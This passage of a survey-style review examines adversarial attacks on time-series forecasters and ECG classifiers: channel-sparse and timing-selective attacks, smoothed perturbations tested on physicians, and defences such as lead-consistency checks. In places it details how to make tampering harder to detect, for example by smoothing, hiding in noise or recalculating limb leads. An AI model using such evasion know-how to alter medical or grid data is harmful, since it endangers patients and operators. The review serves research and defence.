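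The attack's target is the true future plus 10%, so moving a forecast closer to the target can make it more accurate. On one of the datasets, the forecasts of a network called PatchTST miss the true values by 0.405 on average without an attack. A forecast that hit the target exactly would miss them by a tenth of their typical size, probably around 0.1 in standardised data, and so would be much more accurate. The attack cut the distance to the target from 0.420 to 0.340, which shows that an attacker can steer the forecast but not that the steering does harm. In an untargeted test on the same data, Fre-CW raised the error from 0.405 to 0.498, less than the 0.531 that PGD achieved. On a second dataset, it raised the error from 0.336 to 0.552, more than PGD's 0.514.

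### Leaving the target channel alone

An attacker can also restrict which channels change. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, distorted the forecast for one channel by altering only other channels. Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts the demand of ten customers with one model. To distort the forecast for customer 1, the attacker alters the recorded consumption of customer 5, and anyone who checks customer 1's history finds nothing wrong. This works because the model has learned links between the channels. The attack has to meet three conditions:

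- largest single change ≤ η
- number of altered channels ≤ κ
- change to the target channel = 0

The attacker tries to halve or double the original forecast. The simpler version of the attack runs PGD on all channels, adds up the absolute changes in each, keeps the changes in the κ channels with the largest totals and undoes the rest. Another version learns a probability of altering each channel, then draws the channels at random using those probabilities. It meets the limit κ only on average, so a single attack may alter more than κ channels.

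Liu and colleagues tested both versions on sets of ten channels with 96 hours of history. They measured the error with a quantile loss, which scores the whole range of values a model considers likely. The percentages below are calculated from their average losses.

| Channels the attacker may alter | Electricity, simpler version | Electricity, random version | Traffic, simpler version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
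| 1 | +20% | +50% | −4% |
| 3 | +60% | +149% | −6% |
| 5 | +102% | +214% | +21% |
| 7 | +134% | +243% | +59% |
| 9 | +190% | +255% | +103% |

The traffic test has two target channels, so the attacker could alter at most eight others.

The claim that one channel is enough rests on weak evidence. In the simpler electricity attack, the average loss rose from 0.285 to 0.341, but this rise is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.17 and 0.21 around those averages. On the traffic data, altering one or three channels slightly improved the forecast. Liu and colleagues also used traffic data to attack Informer, a network that predicts single values. Altering at most one channel made practically no difference, while altering up to nine raised the squared error 24-fold. Altering half or more of the channels clearly does serious harm, but whether one channel suffices depends on the data and the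 model.

The attacker also needs to know how the model links the channels. When Liu and colleagues designed the changes to channel 5 with a model that forecasts each channel separately, the loss for channel 1 rose only from 0.288 to 0.322. When they used the joint model instead, it rose to 0.390.

### Are fewer altered channels harder to notice?

Changes to fewer channels are harder to notice for a person who looks at only some of the charts. If a reviewer opens three of ten charts at random, the chance of seeing an altered channel is 30% when the attacker has changed one channel and 92% when the attacker has changed five. An automatic check can cover all ten channels, so the size of the changes matters more. If an attacker puts the same total squared change into one channel instead of spreading it evenly over ten, the change in that channel is about 3.2 times as large.

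Liu and colleagues don't raise the cap when they alter fewer channels, but the cap is already loose. Each value may change by up to half of the largest reading in the history, which, as they write the formula, is taken across all ten channels. If the largest customer peaks at 100 kW and a small one at 10 kW, the small customer's readings could change by 50 kW, five times their peak. A range check for each customer would catch a change that large. Liu and colleagues argue that altering few channels makes the attack less perceptible, but they did not test this with viewers or a detector.

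A sparse attack may also be easier to catch with a consistency check between channels, like the one between onshore and offshore wind. If readings from traffic sensors along a motorway normally rise and fall together, changing one creates a mismatch that changing them all in step would not. A defender can predict each channel from the others and investigate differences that are unusually large compared with those in unaltered data. This check works poorly for a channel that is only weakly related to the others, but such a channel may be less useful to the attacker, unless the model has learned a relationship that isn't real.

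An alternative is to let a detector set the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses a small neural network as the detector. The attacks raised the average error almost sixfold for San Francisco traffic, by 14% for river flow and by only 0.3% for daily births in the United States.

### Foundation models and the latest readings

Attackers can limit how many time steps they alter instead of how many channels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested such attacks on six foundation models, which learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. The attacker could alter at most a share r of the 128 readings in a window, each by at most ε, and the researchers varied both r and ε from 0.25 to 1.

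By default the attacker alters the latest readings, so r = 0.25 means altering the last 32. Zhang and colleagues chose this default after finding that the 25 positions with the steepest gradients in each window lay mostly near the end. This is plausible, since the latest readings indicate the level from which the forecast should start.

The table shows the increase in error as a multiple of the original error, so 1 means the error doubled. Each range covers eight datasets, with results averaged over all budgets. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries small changes and keeps those that increase the error.

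| Model | PGD | SimBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 15 to 49 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| Moirai | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| UniTS | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.1 |

TimesFM is an extreme case, so its results should not be taken as typical of the group. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. An attacker with full knowledge could also use SimBA, so TimeMoE's low figures under PGD reflect a failure of PGD more than a robust model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's routing of inputs to different sub-networks disrupts the gradient. PGD does not apply to TabPFN-TS and Chronos because they convert readings into discrete categories.

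Zhang and colleagues also tried to flip forecasts upside down, much like the mirror attack on electricity prices. On average, PGD closed 58% of the distance to the flipped forecast for TimesFM, and between 22% and 48% for the other three models.

A limit on the share of altered steps means less in a stream than for a single forecast. Suppose an attacker has altered the last 32 of 128 readings and wants to distort the next forecast too. The attacker must alter the new reading as well, and the 32 old changes are still in the window. If the attack continues for 96 more steps, all 128 readings will be altered. The attacker could keep the share at a quarter only by restoring old readings, which the comparison of stored inputs would reveal, or by stopping after 32 steps.

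The single history may also help to explain why studies disagree about the effect of window length. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened a foundation model's window from 128 to 512 readings and let PGD alter half of them, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold. The longer window gave the attacker 256 readings to alter instead of 64. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* finds less damage as the window grows from 48 to 120. With a single history, a longer window also makes each altered reading an input to more forecasts, so the same change has to work for all of them.

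### A budget that depends on the unit

Zhang and colleagues adapt the cap to each series by multiplying ε by the variance of the window. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so its unit is the square of the data's unit. The permitted change therefore depends on the unit used to record the data, as the German load example shows for a standard deviation of 9 GW and ε = 0.25.

| Unit of the data | Standard deviation | Variance | Permitted change |
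| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MW | 9,000 | 81,000,000 | 20,250,000 MW |
| GW | 9 | 81 | 20.25 GW |
| TW | 0.009 | 0.000081 | about 0.00002 TW, or 20 MW |

Multiplying by the standard deviation would give 2.25 GW in every case.

The formula causes no problem if each window already has a variance of 1. Most of the six models standardise the window internally, but the paper describes the changes as applying to the raw input, before that step. However, the step size suggests that the attack used scaled data. PGD took 300 steps of 0.05, so no value could move by more than 15. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack increased TimesFM's error on the US births dataset 30-fold, which a change of 15 could hardly do when there are roughly 10,000 births a day.

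If the data were standardised, the budgets were 0.25 to 1 standard deviations, or 2.5 to 10 times the level at which Kortmann and Cramer thought a person would notice. The averages in the table are therefore weak evidence about subtle changes, although the paper calls the perturbations "minimal".

### Attacking only at selected moments

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose when to attack. Its network predicts household electricity data one minute ahead and gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a set probability. The attack starts whenever this interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones, so it affects fewer than 10% of time steps. The budget is a share of the data's full range rather than a number of standard deviations, so 0.05 means 0.5 kW for a household whose recorded power runs from 0 to 10 kW.

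With FGSM and a budget of 0.05, choosing when to attack produced a typical error of 0.253 on the attacked steps, compared with 0.117 for an earlier strategy without that choice. The largest gap across 25 houses in Texas was a factor of 2.4. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues conclude that well-timed attacks do far more damage.

The comparison doesn't establish that. The paper treats a wide interval as a sign of confidence, but a wide interval normally means the model is unsure. The selective attack therefore picks moments that are hard to forecast anyway. The paper measures its error only at those moments and doesn't report what the error there was before the attack. The results at different budgets suggest that much of it was already present. When the FGSM budget tripled to 0.15, the error of the selective attack rose by only 17%, from 0.253 to 0.297, while that of the non-selective attack doubled,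 from 0.117 to 0.237. Extending both trends in a straight line to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.23 and 0.06. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the attack caused little of the gap.

The share of altered readings may also exceed 10%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs the input for a selected forecast and leaves the other inputs clean. But each input contains many readings, most of which also appear in the next input. If the altered readings return to normal a minute later, comparing stored inputs would expose the attack. If they stay false, they also affect forecasts that the attacker did not select.

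Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues did run a detector and reported its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For FGSM at 0.05, the score fell from 0.369 to 0.165 when the attack was selective. But F1 also depends on how common attacks are. A detector that flags everything scores 0.18 if a tenth of the inputs are altered and 0.67 if half are. They report that the detector still caught a large fraction of the selective attacks but also flagged many clean inputs, so the low score was due to false alarms.

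The score of only 0.018 under a momentum variant of BIM, which carries over part of each earlier step, is stronger evidence of stealth. If a tenth of the inputs were altered, the detector must have missed more than 90% of the altered ones. On the Texas data, the same attack scored 0.231, barely below the non-selective version's 0.244.

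## Electrocardiograms read by physicians: smoothness as a disguise

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage at the skin. In a healthy heart, every beat repeats nearly the same sequence of a small rounded wave, a sharp spike and a broader wave. Physicians know this shape, whereas grid operators have no fixed shape to expect in the next day's wind output. An attack on an ECG therefore has to leave the shape intact to escape notice. Researchers have tested whether physicians notice such attacks by showing them altered ECGs, a more direct test than those used in electricity or traffic forecasting.

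*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes two people who might alter an ECG. One is a cardiologist who wants to mislead an insurer's automatic checks, and the other is a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way to an online diagnosis service. In either case, a physician may later look at the trace.

### Why ordinary attacks leave square edges

After enough steps of PGD or BIM, the changes to most readings have reached the upper or lower limit of the budget, so the perturbation jumps back and forth between two levels. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) capped the change at 10 units, which *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives as 10 microvolts, about 1% of the main spike of a typical heartbeat. At 300 readings a second, the perturbation can jump by 20 microvolts in about 3 milliseconds, stay level for several readings and jump back.

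Neither a heart nor an electrode normally produces a signal that alternates between two fixed levels. The heart's voltage rises and falls as activation spreads through the heart muscle. Breathing adds a slow wave, tense muscles add irregular noise, and a loose electrode causes drift or large jumps. The square edges of an alternating pattern are easiest to see in the nearly flat stretch between beats.

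Averaging each change with its neighbours removes the edges. If five changes in a row are +10, −10, +10, −10 and +10, their average is +2, but five changes of +10 still average +10. Smoothing a finished attack would therefore remove much of it, so Han and colleagues put the averaging inside the search, where the gradient pushes towards changes that keep the same direction for several readings. They combine averages over 5 to 19 readings, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. The cap stays at 10 microvolts, which is enough partly because a 30-second recording has 9,000 readings to alter.

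### Two physicians and two questions

In their 2020 *Nature Medicine* study, Han and colleagues used 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each with a single lead, the ECG term for a channel. The recordings fall into four categories: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. A 13-layer convolutional network, trained on 90% of the recordings, classified the rest with 88% accuracy.

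The smoothed white-box attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. An attack on an atrial fibrillation recording counted as a success only if the network labeled it "normal", while for the other categories any wrong label counted. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) wrongly describes the 74% as normal traces that the network took for atrial fibrillation.

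One specialist in general medicine and one in the heart's electrical system then looked at the traces. They answered two different questions.

| Question | Traces shown | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do these two traces belong to the same category? | 250 pairs, smoothed attack | "Same" for 246.5 pairs (98.6%) |
| Which of these two traces is the altered one? | 100 pairs, ordinary PGD | 95% correct |
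| Which of these two traces is the altered one? | 100 pairs, smoothed attack | 62% correct |

The answers to the first question show that the physicians thought the attack left the diagnosis unchanged, so the network's changed diagnosis was an error. But the test was easy to pass, because every pair consisted of a trace and its altered copy, and a reader who always answered "same" would have scored 250. Including some pairs with different diagnoses would have shown how carefully the two physicians were looking.

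The second question measures stealth, and guessing would score 50% on it. The heart specialist scored 65% and the other physician 59%. Guessing would get 65 or more out of 100 right only about 0.2% of the time, and 59 or more about 4% of the time. So the smoothed traces were hard to tell apart from the originals, but Han and colleagues overstate the result when they call them indistinguishable. If the physicians guessed whenever they didn't spot the alteration, their average score of 62% means they spotted it in 24% of pairs, compared with 90% for ordinary PGD.

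Smoothness may not fully explain that drop. Averaging can only shrink a perturbation, so the smoothed changes were probably smaller as well as smoother. Display scale also matters. Standard ECG paper shows 1,000 microvolts as 10 mm, so a change of 10 microvolts moves the line by 0.1 mm. The physicians could hardly have spotted 95% of the PGD traces at that size, so they presumably saw them enlarged.

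A choice between two traces also can't measure false alarms, because the reader knows that one is altered. In a clinic, a physician sees one trace and has no reason to suspect it. We can roughly convert these results to detection rates by assuming that a reader's suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for altered and unaltered traces. A physician who wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered traces would then catch about 75% of the PGD traces and 11% of the smoothed ones. These figures come from only two readers, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the difference.

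### A correct diagnosis from a suspicious trace

A study by Chen, Huang and colleagues shows how easily an attack can pass the first test and fail the second. They used the same public recordings but a different network, and their attacks made it give a chosen wrong label nearly 100% of the time. One version kept the total squared change small. Another minimised roughness, measured by how much the steps between successive perturbation values vary. A third combined the two.

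Three cardiologists read 48 traces in random order: 12 originals and three altered versions of each. They diagnosed each trace separately, which is closer to clinical work than comparing pairs. All three gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original.

The diagnosis test couldn't separate the unsmoothed attack from the smoothed ones, although Chen, Huang and colleagues describe the unsmoothed version's small repeated peaks as almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. They suggest this happened because most of the changes lay in the valleys between peaks, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the distance between peaks.

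They conclude that the attack did not arouse suspicion, but they never asked the cardiologists to pick out the altered traces. The cardiologists attributed the subtle changes to instrument noise, so they had seen at least some of them. This may be enough for an attacker, since a physician who blames the instrument will not look for tampering. But the physician may also repeat the recording, and a second trace would expose the attack unless the attacker altered that one too. Chen, Huang and colleagues asked 57 online volunteers which of two altered traces looked closer to the original, and the volunteers chose the smooth one in 81% of the comparisons. This supports smoothing as a way to preserve a trace's appearance, but it does not measure whether people can detect the attack.

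A small test can miss an expert's ability to tell real ECGs from generated ones. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists judged whether each of 50 ECGs was real or generated by a model, and scored 52%, 44% and 44%, which is close to guessing. But with 50 traces, a cardiologist whose true accuracy was 62%, as in the study by Han and colleagues, would score significantly above chance less than half the time.

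### A penalty for roughness

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*, achieve smoothness with a penalty instead of an average. They extended the work in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). Their attack looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · (change in the classifier's output) + α · (L2 norm of r) + λ · Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

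The first term rewards a larger KL divergence between the classifier's original and altered output probabilities. The second keeps the perturbation small. The last adds up the differences between neighbouring perturbation values, so a larger λ penalizes roughness more.

The table shows this sum for four perturbations, each with five values and a largest change of 0.1. The last column shows the sum of the squared changes in slope. Pialla and colleagues use this measure to compare the smoothness of whole series, but they also divide it by the length of the series, which is not done here.

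| Perturbation | Values | Sum of differences | Squared changes in slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zigzag | +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Hump | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Step | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Ramp | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A cap on the largest change does not distinguish the zigzag from the hump, while the penalty is four times as large for the zigzag as for the hump. But the penalty is the same for a step and a ramp, and lower for both than for the hump. It discourages repeated jumps but does little to prevent a single square edge, which is part of what makes an ordinary attack noticeable on an ECG. The measure in the last column distinguishes the step from the ramp, so it would probably make a better penalty for this purpose.

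Pialla and colleagues attacked a classifier on 128 public datasets, most of them unrelated to the heart. The smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM overall, but on almost every dataset it did worse than the same attack without the roughness penalty. In tests on two datasets, raising λ reduced the number of successes further. Pialla and colleagues reason that spikes and sawtooth patterns help to fool the classifier, so removing them makes the attack less effective.

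Their evidence that the smooth attack goes unnoticed is much weaker than their evidence that it does damage. They plotted one series from a dataset on beef under each attack and judged by eye that only the smooth perturbation was unnoticeable. In that example it was also the largest by the L2 norm, so total size can be a poor guide to visibility. But they had designed the attack themselves and could see the original curve as they judged. A small trained detector was also less accurate on the smooth attack, at 54.5% compared with 62% for BIM, where guessing would give 50%.

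They tested whether the altered series kept their true category by using an algorithm that gives each series the label of its most similar known series. In most of about 20 datasets, the majority of labels stayed the same. But in three datasets, the algorithm put all the altered series into a single category. Without human readers, it is hard to tell whether the attack had really changed what those series showed or had caused the second algorithm to make errors too.

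### SFAttack and the opposite disguise

Gu and colleagues argue that the slow waves in a perturbation make it noticeable, and they designed an attack called SFAttack around that idea. It first finds the shapelet, the segment that best separates one category from the others. It concentrates the changes there and perturbs the rest of the series at a tenth of the strength. It then splits the perturbation by frequency, deletes the slowest quarter of the frequencies and enlarges the rest to restore the perturbation's total size.

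They measured imperceptibility using the L2 norm, the dynamic time warping distance (which compares the shapes of two series after stretching them in time to match), and the amount of low-frequency content in the perturbation. The table shows the results for one of three classifiers on ECG data.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 norm | Shape distance | Slow content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 76.2% | 15.8 | 216 | 4.9 |
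| PGD | 84.6% | 13.3 | 194 | 4.1 |
| Smooth attack by Pialla and colleagues | 80.4% | 14.3 | 210 | 5.0 |
| SFAttack | 83.5% | 10.3 | 151 | 2.3 |

Gu and colleagues report that SFAttack reduced perturbation size by about 17.4% across three datasets and three classifiers, with a comparable success rate. The reported sizes are useful only for comparing attacks, because they are far above the stated budget of 0.25, perhaps because they are totals over many series.

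Only the researchers looked at the altered series. The third measure is also circular, because it rewards perturbations for having little slow content, which the attack deletes. The changes are not very local either, since the segment covers half of the series. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a random segment of the same length, the success rate on ECG data against another classifier fell only from 82.6% to 81.9%, although the perturbation grew by 15%.

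The physicians' scores in the study by Han and colleagues suggest the opposite. Removing the fast-changing part of the perturbation, which SFAttack keeps, made it much harder to spot. No one has directly compared the two approaches with the same readers, but the only expert evidence for ECGs favours smooth perturbations.

Fast ripple is also easier to filter out. At 300 readings a second, the slowest quarter of the frequencies is everything below about 37 Hz. Many heart monitors remove everything above about 40 Hz to suppress muscle noise and power-supply hum, so they would remove most of the ripple SFAttack leaves. Diagnostic ECGs usually keep frequencies up to about 150 Hz because the sharp spike contains useful detail. A hospital could run the classifier on both the 40 Hz and 150 Hz versions of a trace and look more closely if the diagnoses differ. This would not stop a smooth attack,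 because the filter does not remove it.

### Real noise as cover

A perturbation is harder to notice on a noisy recording, and ordinary noise can be far larger than these attacks. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added real recordings of drift, electrode movement and body motion to the ECGs of 2,678 people. The combined noise had roughly 30% to 55% of the signal's typical strength. If the signal typically deviates from its average by 200 microvolts, the noise is about 60 to 110 microvolts, or 6 to 11 times the cap in the study by Han and colleagues.

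But they chose this level to make sure that the noise had an effect. Most of the original recordings were almost free of noise and would have done little to hide an attack. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* warns that models developed on clean recordings may do worse in emergencies or on wearable devices, where motion and poor contact are common. A perturbation would also be easiest to hide in those settings.

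The type of noise matters too. Breathing drift is slow, and *TRACE* (2026), which tests an ECG model under simulated faults, represents it as two waves over ten seconds. The smoothed changes of Han and colleagues last tens of milliseconds, so they would not look much like drift, and a filter for drift would not remove them. Muscle noise is more like SFAttack's ripple. To blend in, an attacker has to match the noise of the particular recording, and a defender can compare an unusual ripple with other recordings from the same machine.

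Jia and Liao argue that physicians dismiss jitter as a technical fault, so an attacker would do better with larger, smooth changes that resemble a real disorder. Such an attack fails Han and colleagues' first test by design, because it is meant to change the physician's diagnosis as well as the model's. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the altered traces plausible, but they give no number of readers, traces or correct answers, so their claim has less support than the 62% figure, which came from two physicians. A natural check would be to compare the trace with an earlier ECG from the same patient, since a sudden new disorder should prompt a repeat recording anyway.

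### Checking whether the leads agree

A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, and six of them come from just three electrodes on the limbs. This makes four of the six redundant:

- III = II − I
- aVR = −(I + II) / 2
- aVL = I − II / 2
- aVF = II − I / 2

Suppose that at one moment lead I is 400 microvolts and lead II is 900, so lead III is 500. An attacker who alters each lead separately by 10 microvolts might turn these into 410, 890 and 510. Lead III should now be 480, so the mismatch is 30 microvolts, three times the change to any one lead.

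Real recordings fit the equations closely. *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments (2026)* compares recorded limb leads with calculated ones in three datasets. If its figures are in decibels, as is usual, the mismatch is at most about 2% of the signal's strength and often below 0.5%. For a signal of 200 microvolts, that is about 4 microvolts or less, so a threshold of 15 microvolts should detect the example above with very few false alarms.

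The check can also distinguish tampering from electrode noise. A disturbance at the right arm electrode changes leads I and II by the same amount and does not affect lead III, so the equations still hold. Fuzz that appears in lead III but in no other limb lead cannot come from any electrode.

An attacker who knows the equations can alter leads I and II and recalculate the other four limb leads. The altered recording then passes the check, but the attacker can choose only eight leads freely instead of twelve. The six chest leads have no such exact equations, although Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, discard four of them on the grounds that they can be derived from the other leads. The check cannot be used on recordings from a single-lead device, such as those of Han and colleagues, because there are no other leads to compare.

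Other body signals can fill that gap. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes a detector that compares the ECG with arterial blood pressure, since the same heartbeat drives both. It also warns that an attacker may be able to fool the detector along with the classifier. A very small perturbation might not disturb the match between the two signals, but a pulse could still expose the false diagnosis. If the network reports atrial fibrillation and the pulse is perfectly regular, someone should look at the trace. The spacing of the ECG's own peaks allows the same check without a second sensor.

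### Models that are harder to fool

Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, is the most common defence. When Pialla and colleagues did this with their smooth attack, its success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, and to zero on 72 of them. But they trained and tested against the same kind of attack. Jia and Liao found that training on ordinary PGD, a cruder attack, also protected an ECG model against their smooth attack, while training on the smooth attack alone gave almost no protection against PGD.

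Adversarial training can also lower a model's accuracy on unaltered recordings. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, found that the loss was slight on the single-lead recordings but considerable on 12-lead recordings with nine categories.

Chen, Si and colleagues report scores of 91% and 83% under PGD on two ECG datasets. Each score multiplies the accuracy without an attack by the average accuracy over a range of budgets, so the average accuracy under attack was at least that high. On the second dataset, the largest budget was 10% of a lead's peak, around ten times the cap Han and colleagues used. These are strong results, but PGD may be a poor test of this network because its final layers pass on only the largest of many differences, so most inputs have a gradient of zero there. The TimeMoE forecaster also looked robust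 under PGD until a black-box attack did more damage.

Another defence is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a trace and can guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the result. Running the model many times is slow for live monitoring. *CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) reports matching the guaranteed robustness of smoothing with a single run, by training the model to rely on the shape of the heartbeat and ignore artefacts. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review, finds that few cardiovascular studies offer such guarantees or test their models under attack.

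Wiedeman and Wang instead try to detect unreliable diagnoses. They train several networks to use different features, for example by giving each a different band of frequencies, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all in the same way. If the networks disagree, the system marks the diagnosis as uncertain and a physician can review the trace. Teaching the networks to use different features added only about 10 minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network. On the single-lead recordings, the combined method was best at separating reliable from unreliable diagnoses under strong attacks. The review can work even if the physician doesn't notice the tampering, as long as they diagnose the trace correctly.

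## Heartbeat traces shown to 65 volunteers

A physician reading an ECG normally has no unaltered copy beside it and judges the trace by what such traces usually look like. Wang and colleagues designed their attack, TSFool, with this in mind. They argue that the smallest change that fools a model is not always the least noticeable, because a reviewer compares a trace with its class (the category it truly belongs to), not with the original. They also showed volunteers altered heartbeats and asked them to compare these with their class.

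### Distance from a class

Wang and colleagues measure how well a trace hides in its class with the Camouflage Coefficient. For a trace that belongs to class i but that the model assigns to class j, the coefficient is

C = (distance from the average of class i ÷ dᵢ) / (distance from the average of class j ÷ dⱼ)

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the average distances between each class's members and their class average, which correct for one class being more varied than the other. A value below 1 means the trace is relatively closer to its true class. If the value is above 1, Wang and colleagues consider the attack partly failed, because the trace now resembles the class the model chose.

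For example, suppose a heartbeat consists of two readings, the height of the main spike and the height of the wave after it. Normal heartbeats average (10, 4) and typically lie 2 units from that average. Abnormal ones average (4, 4) and typically lie 3 units from theirs. The original heartbeat is normal, with readings of (8, 4), and either of two changes would make the model classify it as abnormal.

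| Altered heartbeat | Size of change (L2 norm) | Distance from normal ÷ 2 | Distance from abnormal ÷ 3 | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6.5, 4) | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.83 | 2.1 |
| (10, 5) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.03 | 0.25 |

The second change is about 50% larger, but the result is a more typical normal heartbeat than the original was.

A change like the second one works only if the model already makes mistakes near the middle of a class. TSFool finds such a mistake by looking for a trace that the model misclassifies but that a simpler stand-in model, which groups traces by their visible values, gets right. It then takes the most similar trace of the same class that the model classifies correctly, moves it towards the misclassified one until the label is about to change, and adds a little noise to change it. The result looks typical because it is nearly a blend of two real heartbeats from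 one class.

However, the coefficient does not measure smoothness. If a class averages 4, 4, 4, 4, then the traces 5, 3, 5, 3 and 5, 5, 5, 5 are equally far from that average, but only the first has the zigzag that let physicians detect ordinary PGD.

A low coefficient can also help a defender who knows which label the model chose. By definition, a trace with a coefficient below 1 is relatively closer to another class than to the one the model assigned. A hospital could calculate the same distances for every incoming trace and review those where another class is closer. The better TSFool hides a trace in its true class, the more clearly this check would flag it. The check would raise many false alarms where the classes overlap, because it is a second, cruder classifier.

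Across ten single-channel datasets, the average coefficient was 0.81 for TSFool and 0.99 for PGD. Boundary Attack, a black-box method, came closest to TSFool with an average of 0.88. On two datasets, TSFool's coefficient was 1.60 and 1.13, and its designers count values above 1 as failures.

### What the volunteers chose

The volunteers were 29 men and 36 women aged 18 to 60. The heartbeats came from ECG200, a public dataset with two classes. Each study had seven questions. In the first study, each question showed one TSFool heartbeat in red in two figures, once over blue traces of its original class and once over blue traces of the wrong class. The volunteers chose the figure in which it fitted better. In the second study, both figures showed the original class, one with a TSFool heartbeat and the other with the same heartbeat altered by PGD.

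| Votes by question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study: original class | 20 | 13 | 55 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 31 | 258 |
| First study: wrong class | 41 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 28 | 164 |
| First study: neutral | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 33 |
| Second study: TSFool | 54 | 58 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 396 |
| Second study: PGD | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 45 |
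| Second study: neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The first result is weak because all 65 volunteers judged the same seven heartbeats. The original class got 57% of the 455 votes, but if each majority were a coin toss, it would still win at least five of the seven questions 23% of the time. On the first two questions, most volunteers agreed with the model's supposedly wrong label, so the attack may have changed what those traces show.

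The study also lacks a baseline. The model classifies only 74% of unaltered ECG200 heartbeats correctly, which suggests that the classes are hard to separate, so volunteers might also misclassify many unaltered heartbeats.

The second result is much clearer, since TSFool won all seven questions by a wide margin. But it doesn't show that the coefficient is a better guide than the size of the change, because PGD's changes were also larger. They averaged 9.2% of the data's range on this dataset, compared with 4.4% for TSFool, so the difference in size could also explain the votes.

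Boundary Attack would have been a better comparison for TSFool. Its changes averaged only 1.8%, but its coefficient was 0.85, compared with 0.63 for TSFool. If volunteers still preferred the TSFool heartbeats, that would support the argument that the smallest change is not the least noticeable.

Neither study had participants judge whether a heartbeat had been altered. If people would flag 95% of PGD heartbeats and 60% of TSFool ones as altered, they would probably still say that the TSFool ones fit better. The physicians in Han and colleagues' study did have to pick out the altered trace.

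### How to test whether people notice

Research on images offers a better model. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that change an image's colours or regenerate it with an image model. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". They saw the images one at a time, without the original for comparison. Before starting, they had to find the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs, and six further items checked their attention during the study.

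Fazlija and colleagues also avoid the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference between altered and real images as proof that people can't tell them apart. Small studies often find no significant difference simply because they are small. The researchers count an attack as imperceptible only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points in the average rating, in either direction. None of the six attacks met this standard.

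A test for heartbeats could follow the same plan. Readers would see one trace at a time, at the scale used in a clinic, without the original or the class drawn behind it, and say whether someone had altered it. The researchers would count both hits and false alarms. The unaltered traces should include ordinary faults such as drift and muscle noise, since a reader who flags every odd trace would otherwise seem better at spotting attacks than they are. The readers should be people who interpret ECGs professionally and have practised on examples of the attack, because a hospital that expected tampering would train its staff.

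The number of traces matters as well. If a reader flags 10% of the altered traces and 10% of the unaltered ones, the true detection rate could still plausibly be 16 percentage points above the false alarm rate with 20 traces of each kind, but only about 7 points above it with 100 of each.

Researchers could use the same method to set an attack budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 images were perturbed, after seeing examples of a strong perturbation and a barely visible one. The survey used perturbations of several sizes. A similar survey with charts of load and wind would give a detection rate for each budget, whereas Kortmann and Cramer based their limit of 0.1 on the curves for a single day.

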